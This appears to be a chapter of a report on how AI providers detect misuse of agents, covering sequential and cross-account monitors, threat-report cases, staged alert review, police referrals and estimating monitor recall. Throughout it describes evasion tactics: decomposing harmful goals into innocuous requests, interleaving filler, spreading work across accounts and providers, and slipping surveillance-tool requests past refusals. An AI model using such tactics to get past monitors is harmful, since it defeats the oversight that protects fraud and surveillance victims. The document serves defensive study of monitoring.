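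Even so, a 3% flag rate per request means a higher chance of a flag over a whole task. If flags were independent, a task of six requests would have about a 17% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.97^6). Roughly five in six such tasks would still have none.

Attackers can use an open model whose refusals someone has removed, but it may be too weak to carry out the attack. Kothamasu and colleagues tested a small model of this kind, which refused none of the 253 tasks but was too weak to complete any. An attacker can make up for this weakness by having the model delegate parts of the work to a stronger one. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a weaker model that solved none of 12 tasks by itself reached a solve rate of 64% by delegating pieces to a stronger model within a single session. Providers of the strongest models therefore have to expect requests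 that look harmless but are part of an attacker's plan.

### Monitors that follow the whole conversation

A sequential monitor addresses this by scoring the whole conversation so far after each new message, based on what all the requests would achieve together. In the invoice example, the request for a new email account would probably score low by itself but higher after a search for the person who handles payments and a draft in a supplier's name.

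Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in 2025, along with a dataset called DecomposedHarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared several monitor designs on the dataset's 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks. Each harmful goal was split across three to thirteen requests, typically seven. An open language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and made up the tools' results, so no real system was involved.

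In the main comparison, Gemma also served as the monitor. It gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over five attempts. The researchers chose the threshold that caught the most misuse while flagging at most 10% of harmless tasks. The sequential monitor had a recall of 96%, compared with 78% for a monitor that saw only the agent's current message. The 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory, and suggests that many of these tasks contain at least one step that looks bad by itself, unlike most of the requests Kothamasu and colleagues used.

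Pramod and colleagues also reran the instructions from the 2025 monitor, which scores the user's messages and the tools' results but leaves out the agent's replies. The simplest version reached a recall of 94%. Versions that gave the monitor eight worked examples scored between 10% and 31% of harmless tasks at the top of the scale, so no threshold could bring their false positive rate below the 10% limit.

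A user can also mix harmless requests with harmful ones to break up the pattern. To test this, the researchers set a 50% chance of inserting an unrelated harmless request between each harmful request and the next. The average harmful trace grew from about 30 messages to 42, but recall fell by only one to five percentage points. A monitor that sees the whole conversation can apparently ignore a moderate amount of irrelevant material. An always-on agent's record may cover weeks of almost entirely ordinary work, which is a much harder case than any in this test.

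A sequential monitor rereads the conversation at each new message, which costs money. If a trace has *n* messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once processes *n* messages, while a sequential monitor processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For 30 messages, that is 465, or 15.5 times as many. The provider can reduce this cost by reusing computation from earlier messages or by using a small model. Qwen3.5 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, still reached 88% recall on the tasks without added requests, compared with 97% or 98% for the best larger models.

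Larger models were not always better monitors. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on a quarter of the tasks, reached only 55%. It gave a score of 9 or 10 to nearly 14% of the harmless tasks, so the researchers had to set the threshold at 10 and lost many correct flags.

The 10% limit on false positives is very loose for a consumer product. If one task in 1,000 were misuse, a monitor with 96% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be correct in fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags. A provider could use such flags to choose tasks for a closer automated check, but they would be too unreliable to justify suspending users. With a 2% limit, almost none of the main monitor designs running on Gemma had a usable threshold. The test also used fixed conversations, whereas a real attacker can change approach after being stopped.

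A sequential monitor built to detect misuse by users doesn't replace a monitor for prompt injection. When Pramod and colleagues applied their sequential monitor to hijacked agents, its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. The harmless traces in that test also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored, and the monitor reacted to the instructions whether or not the agent followed them. A version that read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action caught nearly all the hijacked agents and still had a recall of 94% on decomposition attacks.

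All these designs work only if the requests arrive in one conversation. If a user spreads them over several tasks or accounts, no single trace contains the whole plan.

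## Detecting misuse spread over many tasks and accounts

### When every task looks normal

Suppose a man sells five-star reviews to small merchants on an online marketplace. He opens 12 accounts with an agent provider and uses each to post 40 reviews a month, with a separate task for each review. In a typical task, he names a kitchen scale, pastes in two sentences of praise and asks the agent to post them from a shopping account that is already logged in. The agent opens the product page, selects five stars, enters the text and submits the review. A satisfied customer might make the same request. The review is fraudulent because the man has never owned the scale, but the trace doesn't show that.

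After a month, the 12 accounts have posted 480 reviews of unrelated products, nearly all with five stars and many built from the same few sentences. This pattern is much harder to explain innocently, and a monitor can detect it only by comparing tasks.

Weak signals become useful when a provider can add them up across tasks it knows are related. Suppose a single-task monitor flags 3% of fake reviews and 1% of genuine ones, and that flags are independent. An account with 40 fake reviews then has a 70% chance of at least one flag, but an account with 40 genuine reviews also has a 33% chance, so one flag on an account is weak evidence of misuse. If the provider knows that 12 accounts of this size belong together, it can count flags across all 480 tasks. With the same monitor and a threshold of ten flags, it would catch a fake-review operation 91% of the time and wrongly flag about 2% of honest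 groups of the same size.

### Hierarchical summarisation

Adding up flags works only for harms that the single-task monitor already looks for. Anthropic faced this problem when it released computer use, Claude's ability to operate a computer, in October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the company's approach in February 2025, using the example of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with clicks that no interested customer made. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be running a click farm or testing a website. A classifier reduces each interaction to a number, which loses most of the information that could distinguish the two. Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody trained them to find, and having staff read the unflagged traffic would raise privacy concerns and take far too long.

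Anthropic's method instead has a language model write summaries at two levels. The model first summarises each interaction separately, reducing the full prompt and response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small units in which a model processes text and images), to a few hundred tokens. Each summary has a fixed structure covering what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. For the review seller, one summary might record that the user asked for a positive review of a kitchen scale and that the agent posted it.

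The model then summarises these summaries, which are short enough for it to read hundreds at once, usually all from one user. It describes the different ways this person has used the agent, analyses possible harms, and cites interactions that illustrate them. At this stage, 40 reviews of unrelated products would appear together.

To rank the results, Anthropic defines several tiers of harm in the model's instructions, with examples of each. The model assigns each result a tier, and Anthropic uses the tiers to choose cases for human review. Anthropic also instructs the model to flag clearly harmful activity that the definitions don't cover. This instruction led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

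A human reviewer starts with the report on the user's overall activity. If the reviewer agrees that the activity suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because a model could cite only the interactions that fit its conclusion. Anthropic warns or bans the user if the review confirms the violation.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the first level by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which came from internal red-teaming and real use. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries. The team judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether the activity was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy, if a report drew on 300 summaries, about 12 could contain serious errors, so the reviewer has good reason to check the originals.

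The second level is harder to test because a report on overall activity contains more interpretation. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable and say they measured precision and recall against the reviewers' judgments, but they publish no figures. Recall is especially difficult to establish because the reviewers began with the model's reports, so they had little chance of finding misuse that the reports had missed.

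The system found little serious misuse. Claude regularly refused forbidden tasks, and apart from the activity of known red-teamers, the most harmful use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Computer use was then a new and clumsy tool for developers, so this finding is weak evidence about the agents that millions of consumers now use. Anthropic said it was extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where it was also unsure what misuse would look like. It uses a separate system, Clio, to look for broad patterns across many users.

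### Signals that link accounts

If the provider groups tasks by user, the review seller's 12 accounts produce 12 separate reports. Each describes someone who posts more than one review a day, which is unusual but which an enthusiastic shopper might do. To combine the reports, the provider needs evidence that the accounts are connected.

Some of this evidence comes from account records. The seller may have paid for several accounts with the same card or opened them from the same network. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had also reportedly sent phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another investigation, in which shared infrastructure connected a second group of accounts to a contractor who was probably monitoring dissidents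 for Chinese government clients.

Shared details can also be misleading. Members of a family often use one payment card, and everyone in an office may appear to share an internet address. Two of the surveillance operations that Anthropic investigated used the same exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that routes many customers' traffic through the same addresses. Unrelated customers would use that exit point too, so sharing it is a reason to look further but is weak evidence of a link by itself.

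Other signals come from the way people use the agent. The contractor's automated process turned 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings with standard terminology. Anthropic took the volume as a sign of organised, bureaucratic work. The review seller's repeated sentences would be a similar clue, especially if they appeared in several accounts. Timing is less informative for always-on agents, because an honest user's scheduled tasks also run at the same minute every day.

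Rate limits make large operations more expensive because they require more paid accounts. Under ChatGPT agent's original monthly limits, the seller would have needed at least 12 Plus accounts or two Pro accounts for 480 reviews. Rate limits don't detect misuse, but each additional account gives the provider more records to compare.

Linking users is harder when the agent belongs to another company that pays to use the provider's model, because the provider may receive requests from thousands of people through a single business account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a string that stands for one user, made by hashing their username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string, and is designed so that the string doesn't directly reveal the input. OpenAI can therefore recognise that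 40 requests came from one person without receiving that person's name. If it finds misuse, it can tell the developer which user was responsible, and is less likely to cut off the developer's other customers.

OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and they don't always link a person's accounts. A person who registers with two email addresses gets two identifiers, and someone who uses two developers' products may have unrelated usernames. For visitors who haven't logged in, a developer can send a session identifier instead, but it can't connect one visit with the next. OpenAI therefore advises developers to make users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. Neither measure prevents someone from using stolen details.

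### Cases from threat reports

Providers publish some of their larger investigations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's cases start with its detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, or public sources. Its September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like or how often it occurs.

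In one case, agents did much of the attacking. The suspects were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. During several break-ins they stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. Anything they did with the key appeared to come from its legitimate owner.

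Another affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier. In about 34 hours, it also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers. These tokens can give access to accounts without a password. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of this work. Anthropic banned the accounts it connected with the group and worked with authorities and victims to limit the damage, but the attackers had already taken the data.

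Two linked units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies divided the work of building surveillance tools among 16 Claude accounts. Both units' tools fed the same case-management system, called Arman. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for the software behind the surveillance. One tool, a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, collected the identities of social media users in bulk. A member of one of the units had already used it by the time Anthropic banned the accounts. In its account of the case, Anthropic does not say what first raised suspicion or how long detection took.

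*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an investigation that began when WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers invented romantic partners, investment experts and police officers, and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets. They sent those messages over WhatsApp and Telegram, so the messaging companies were better placed than OpenAI to notice the fraud. The scammers' conversations suggest that they had contacted hundreds of targets, and mention individual victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not say how long the network had been active.

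The scammers used ChatGPT as a writing tool, while the other two cases mainly involved software development and attacks on computer networks. None of them involved a consumer browsing agent. The marketplace spam that Sumers and colleagues found is closer to what such an agent might do, but they don't say how long it lasted or how many accounts took part.

### What the provider cannot see

A banned user can open a new account. If the review seller returns with a different card and email address, the provider may be able to recognise him only by his habits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably of Russian origin, that returned after earlier enforcement. Anthropic says it now tracks the digital signatures of those involved in several of its cases so that it can recognise them later. This works best when the returning user keeps the same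 tools or templates. An attacker with stolen API keys may leave no new account to find, because he uses an established customer's account.

Misuse can also involve several providers. The same Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. In the invented example, the seller might write the reviews with one company's chatbot and post them with another company's agent. The first provider would receive requests for short product reviews and the second would receive finished texts to post, so neither would have both the full set of 480 reviews and evidence of where they came from.

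Some of the work may move outside AI services. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. Once someone runs that code on their own computer, OpenAI has no record of what it does. Anthropic encountered a much more serious case in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to help build a telephone surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The system ran locally with other AI models, so banning the consultant's account ended Claude's engineering help but did not shut the system down.

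The provider often doesn't learn how a task turned out. An agent's trace may end with an order confirmation, while the evidence of fraud arrives weeks later, when the real cardholder reads a bank statement. Only the shop may know that someone selling a review of a scale never bought one. This makes it hard for the provider to measure its monitors' recall, because it can't count misuse that nobody has reported.

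### What websites and payment networks can add

The marketplace can check whether each reviewer bought the product, and it receives reviews from every AI provider's agents as well as those posted by hand. A bank knows which payments its customers dispute. A payment network such as Visa can detect one card being tried at many shops. None of them normally has the user's instructions to the agent, which the provider does have, so their information complements the provider's. The WhatsApp lead shows how useful sharing this information can be.

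A website must recognise agents before it can treat them differently from people. This is difficult when an agent uses the customer's browser and account. The simplest solution is for the agent to include its name in its requests, as ordinary browsers do, but a program can omit its name or copy another program's.

A digital signature is harder to fake. The provider signs the agent's requests with a private key, and the website checks each signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves which provider is responsible for the agent, as long as the key hasn't been stolen. The website can then report abuse to that provider, or let the agent through a security check that would otherwise block it.

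Payment networks can give an agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent, perhaps with limits on how much it can spend or where. The bank then knows that an agent made the purchase, and can cancel the number without replacing the customer's card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in 2025, are schemes for identifying shopping agents and handling their payments.

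Identifying an agent doesn't reveal its user's intentions. The review seller's agent could sign every request correctly and still post fake reviews. Identification is also voluntary unless websites refuse agents that don't identify themselves. An agent that does is easier to block for any reason, including a commercial one.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is largely about whether a shop can require agents to identify themselves and keep them out. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which parts of a site they may visit, to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A robots.txt file is only a request, so programs can ignore it.

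That month Amazon also put up a technical barrier to keep Perplexity's Comet browser out of customers' private accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a new version of Comet that got past the barrier. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet's agent did not disclose itself, and said this violated Amazon's conditions of use and harmed customers' shopping experience. Amazon then sued Perplexity.

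Both companies have a financial interest in the outcome. Perplexity accuses Amazon of putting advertisements and sponsored results ahead of efficient shopping, and Amazon was developing its own AI shopping tools, including one that buys from other websites. A rule that lets shops exclude agents would give them more control over automated abuse, but a large shop could also use it to block a competitor's agent that had done nothing harmful.

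In March 2026 Amazon won an injunction from a district judge, who barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first time a federal appeals court had considered how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to AI agents.

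The decision depended on how Comet works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The court concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity. This reasoning may not cover an agent that runs in a remote browser on the provider's computers, as Operator did.

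The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. They stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions on other grounds.

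On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the complaint now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's servers contradicted.

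Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions of use. The block also applied to honest shoppers, and Amazon did not claim in its published objections that Muse's users had committed fraud.

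## How alerts are reviewed and acted on

Attacks are so rare that most flags from a provider's monitors are wrong. A provider that acted on every flag would turn away honest customers, much as Amazon did when it blocked Muse. Providers therefore check alerts in stages and reserve the harshest responses for the few cases that remain after these checks.

### From a million screens to a few cases

The first stage has to use little compute because it runs on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger, slower model, which can read more of the trace and compare it with the user's request. A person reviews only the alerts that the second model could not dismiss.

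Even a first-stage monitor with a low false-positive rate can leave many false alerts for later stages to review. Operator's prompt-injection monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. If the agent handled a million screens and ten carried an attack, then at 99% recall the monitor would raise about 10 true alerts and about 3,360 false ones, for a precision of about 0.3%. The prevalence in this example is invented, but it is close to the rate in the crawl of web addresses by Khodayari and colleagues.

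Users would notice the false alerts. If errors on different screens were independent, a harmless task of 100 screens would have about a 29% chance of at least one false pause (1 − 0.9966^100). Real errors probably cluster, so fewer tasks would have a false pause but some would have several. For example, a page about computer security that quotes an injection might trigger the monitor each time the agent scrolls.

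Suppose a stronger model reviews each flagged screen. It confirms 95% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alerts. A human reviewer then confirms 95% of the remaining attacks and 5% of the remaining false alerts. These rates are invented too.

| Stage | Screens examined | True alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on every screen | 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 3,357 | 0.3% |
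| Stronger model | 3,367 | 9.4 | 67 | 12% |
| Human reviewer | 77 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 73% |

The second stage raises precision about 40-fold. It examines only one screen in 300, so even a model that cost 300 times as much per screen would only about double the total bill. But each stage loses some real attacks, so overall recall falls from 99% to 89%. Later stages cannot recover an attack that the first one missed, which is a reason to set the first threshold low and let the later stages remove the false alarms.

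This arithmetic assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If the stronger model reads the same screen and finds the same security article suspicious, it will remove far fewer false alerts than the table shows. The stronger model helps more when it has different evidence, such as what the agent did after reading the page.

OpenAI monitors its public products both live and afterwards, as it described on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises that document in detail. Some safeguards block dangerous requests or actions as they happen. AI agents and human reviewers later look for misbehaviour by the model and for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, which is the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities. OpenAI considers it an advantage that these later investigations can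 combine evidence from several accounts. Everyday fraud and fake reviews are not among these priorities, so the document is less informative about ordinary consumer misuse.

OpenAI also offers stronger capabilities to vetted security specialists and life scientists through separate programmes, Daybreak and Rosalind. Vetting people in advance means reviewers don't have to guess from each alert whether a question about a cyberattack came from an attacker or a defender.

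The company uses a similar sequence to monitor models during research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes classifiers that need little compute, check every token, and pass anomalies to automated investigators. This is evidence that staged review can run at a large scale, but not that it catches misuse by consumers, because research traffic includes no hostile customers.

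### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can pause a task, warn the user, limit what the account can do, suspend it, ban it or refer the user to the police. How sure the provider needs to be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *W* be the cost of acting on a false alert, *M* the cost of ignoring a true one, and *p* the probability that the alert is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

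*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Suppose a needless pause costs a user 50 cents' worth of time, and an unchecked injection costs $200 on average, including those the agent would have ignored. A pause is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.25% chance of being true. The first stage in the table has a precision of 0.3%, just above that threshold. If banning an honest customer costs $600 and leaving a fraudulent account open costs $400, the provider needs to be at least 60% sure before banning an account. A misuse monitor with the precision in the table would reach that level only after human review.

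These amounts are invented, and real costs change with use. People who see a false warning every few tasks learn to dismiss warnings without reading them, so a true one no longer protects them. The table gives a rough idea of the evidence each response needs.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | One automated flag | A short delay, or an unfinished task if the user is away |
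| Warn the user | One flag and a reason the user can check | Needless worry, and less attention to the next warning |
| Limit the account | Repeated flags, or one that a stronger model confirms | An honest user loses a feature, such as purchases |
| Suspend the account | Strong signs of misuse and a risk that it will continue during the review | All the user's tasks stop |
| Ban the account | A pattern that a person has checked for innocent explanations | An honest user permanently loses the service and any work stored there |
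| Refer to the police | Credible signs of serious harm to someone, assessed by trained staff | An innocent person faces investigation or arrest |

Failing to act can do just as much harm, and in the cases at the bottom of the table, someone may die as a result. Harm can also continue while a case waits for review.

Suspending an always-on agent is more disruptive than suspending a chatbot, because a Dot may be halfway through a refund request or due to pay a bill. Limiting the account may be the better first step. For example, a provider that suspects fake reviews could stop the agent from posting publicly but let it continue to read email and compare prices.

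OpenAI uses graduated steps for at least one kind of misuse, requests for child sexual abuse material. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), people who seek this material may receive a warning from ChatGPT or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations may lead to permanent removal. OpenAI announced the measures in November, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools and support*, and said that some of them direct people to help.

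A warning deters people and also produces evidence of their intent. It gives someone who worded a request badly a chance to stop or explain, so a similar request after a clear warning is less likely to be innocent. This reasoning works less well for fraud, because a professional fraudster may respond to the warning by opening another account.

### Human review and appeals

Who should review an alert depends on who would be the victim. When Operator's monitor paused the agent over a suspected injection, the user decided whether to continue. The user knew the purpose of the task and, as the potential victim, had good reason to stop an attack. A user can answer such an alert within seconds, and the provider's staff don't need to read the page.

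An alert about the user has to go to someone other than the user. OpenAI planned to use its human investigators' findings to improve automated detection for Operator. In its current rules, *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, the company promises "clear review processes" and warns that people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. At Anthropic, a reviewer has to confirm a violation before the company warns or bans anyone.

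At a precision of 12%, a human reviewer dismisses about seven false alerts for each real case, and may come to expect alerts to be false. The trace may also lack the fact needed to judge a case, as in the two password resets, where even a careful reviewer could judge no better than the model. The reviewer could then ask the user for an explanation or limit the account until there is more evidence, but would have little basis for a ban.

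Appeals are useful because they can supply missing facts. For example, a club secretary banned because her messages to all the members looked like spam could explain what the club is, but she needs to know roughly which activity caused the ban. A full explanation would also reveal to a real spammer what the monitor had detected, so providers have a reason to keep explanations vague, even though this makes honest appeals harder.

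The provider can also learn about some of its errors from appeals. If it reversed 50 of 1,000 bans, at least some of those 50 were presumably mistakes, and some users who never appealed may also have been wrongly banned. Appeals don't reveal misuse that the monitors missed, because users who were never flagged have nothing to appeal.

### When to tell the police

The best-documented dispute over a police referral involved a chatbot account rather than a browsing agent, but the case followed the same path from an automated flag to a human decision. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence as possible warnings of real-world violence. Employees reviewed the conversations and the company blocked the account, The Decoder reported, but it did not tell the police. The Peak, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that several employees had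 urged senior leadership to alert the police.

On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The company said it had considered a referral in 2025 but concluded that the account did not meet its higher threshold for one.

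A higher threshold for referring an account to the police than for banning it is reasonable, given the harm each mistake can do. The dispute is about where OpenAI set the threshold and how it applied it. In a letter to the Canadian government that month, OpenAI said that under its revised rules it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and received no answer.

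Under a revised policy that OpenAI described in April, the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for a case to qualify. Trained staff review automated flags in context, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

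In meetings with Canadian politicians, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made further commitments, including a review of previously flagged accounts. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, objected that Altman was offering internal changes instead of government oversight. The objection has some force, because a company that sets its own threshold can change it again. In April, Altman apologised to the community for not telling the police.

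British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California on September 21. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The complaint alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, and that leadership declined. It also alleges that OpenAI again provided ChatGPT to someone it had banned. Its argument about a duty to warn starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company or tested the province's allegations.

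A South Korean lawyer, 정 (2026), examined the case in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*. OpenAI admits that it banned the account and decided not to notify police, but denies that particular executives were involved in the decision not to notify. No one has proven how specific the conversations were or whether a referral would have prevented the killings. 정 also points out that the law may still have required a report even if the case did not meet OpenAI's own threshold.

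정 sees an awkward incentive for providers not to look for dangerous users, because a provider that looks may take on more responsibility than one that never does. It also risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. 정 proposes that a company settle in advance who decides whether to report a user and how they should judge a threat's specificity, target and timing. The company should then keep a record of its reasons that nobody can alter later. Such a record would have made the disagreement over what OpenAI's reviewers recommended much easier to resolve.

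OpenAI reported over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, many more than a handful of exceptional cases. But, as Rijo points out, it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many led to arrests or charges. The total therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the referrals were or what effect the new rules had.

A referral can lead to weeks in detention, as happened in one of the cases that OpenAI cited in support. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The arrest was therefore in June, before the quarter that OpenAI's figure covers.

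The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious gap, because the replies might show that the farmer was writing fiction or repeating an idea the chatbot had suggested. With a browsing agent, the pages it read and the actions it took would matter too, since text planted in a page could have caused an action that looks like the user's own.

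OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The reports are supposed to cover violence prevention and how well the company's safeguards work, with relevant data and anonymised examples. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of account bans.

### Counting the cases that monitors miss

Reviewers can identify which alerts were wrong, so a provider can estimate the precision of its monitors from routine reviews. Recall is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many real cases went unflagged.

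Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own staff's coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months, each within 30 minutes of the session ending. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but OpenAI said it needed more targeted tests before it could confidently measure the share of cases missed in open-ended real traffic.

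Comparing two sources of reports is a standard way to estimate a total that can't be counted directly. Suppose a monitor flags 80 hijacked tasks, users complain about 50, and 40 tasks are in both groups. The monitor caught 40 of the 50 that users noticed, so its recall (the share of hijacked tasks it catches) is about 80%, and the total is about 100 (80 / 0.8). The estimate holds only if the cases users notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. Applied to OpenAI's coding agents, with employee reports as the second source, the method would give a recall of 100%. But employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is presumably also the easiest kind for a monitor to flag, so the true recall could be lower.

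Users' reactions can be a useful second source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find previously unknown failures from users' responses. A user who writes "I never asked you to send that" may reveal a hijacking that left nothing suspicious on the page. Reactions help less with deliberate misuse, because a user who sells fake reviews is content when the agent does as he asks.

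A seeded test measures a monitor's recall without requiring anyone to know how many attacks the real traffic contains. The provider or an outside tester adds known attacks to the traffic and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its estimated recall on attacks of that kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Testers can also add known attacks to the human reviewers' queue to check whether people who dismiss false alerts all day still recognise a real one.

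Seeded tests measure only what the testers thought to plant. Operator's monitor caught 79% of newly discovered attacks until OpenAI updated it. Outside testers reduce this weakness because they don't share the developers' assumptions. In May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT agent, with in-depth access to OpenAI's systems. Consumer fraud and account abuse would need their own seeded tests.

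In a random audit, reviewers draw a sample of unflagged cases from real traffic and check them by hand. But attacks are rare. With ten attacks in a million screens, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged screens would contain an average of only 0.1 attacks, even if the monitor caught nothing. About nine audits in ten would find no attack, so finding none would hardly help reviewers distinguish an excellent monitor from a useless one.

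An audit is more informative if reviewers sample more heavily where missed attacks are likely. They might check one in ten of the tasks that scored just below the threshold, and one in 100,000 of the lower-scoring tasks. If they found three missed attacks in the first group, they would estimate that it contained about 30. Their estimate for the second group would remain uncertain, and that group contains the attacks that the monitor confidently judged harmless.

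Random audits work better when misuse is more common. If one account in 1,000 were posting fake reviews undetected, a sample of 3,000 accounts would contain three of them on average and have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have to look through the activity of nearly 3,000 innocent people to find those accounts, and would recognise them only if the records showed that the reviews were fake.

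## Why detection after the fact often comes too late

A marketplace can still delete a fake review if an audit finds it weeks after an agent posted it. But if an agent emailed a user's bank statement to a stranger, an audit cannot undo the disclosure. How useful after-the-fact monitoring is therefore depends on the kind of harm and on how soon the provider finds it.

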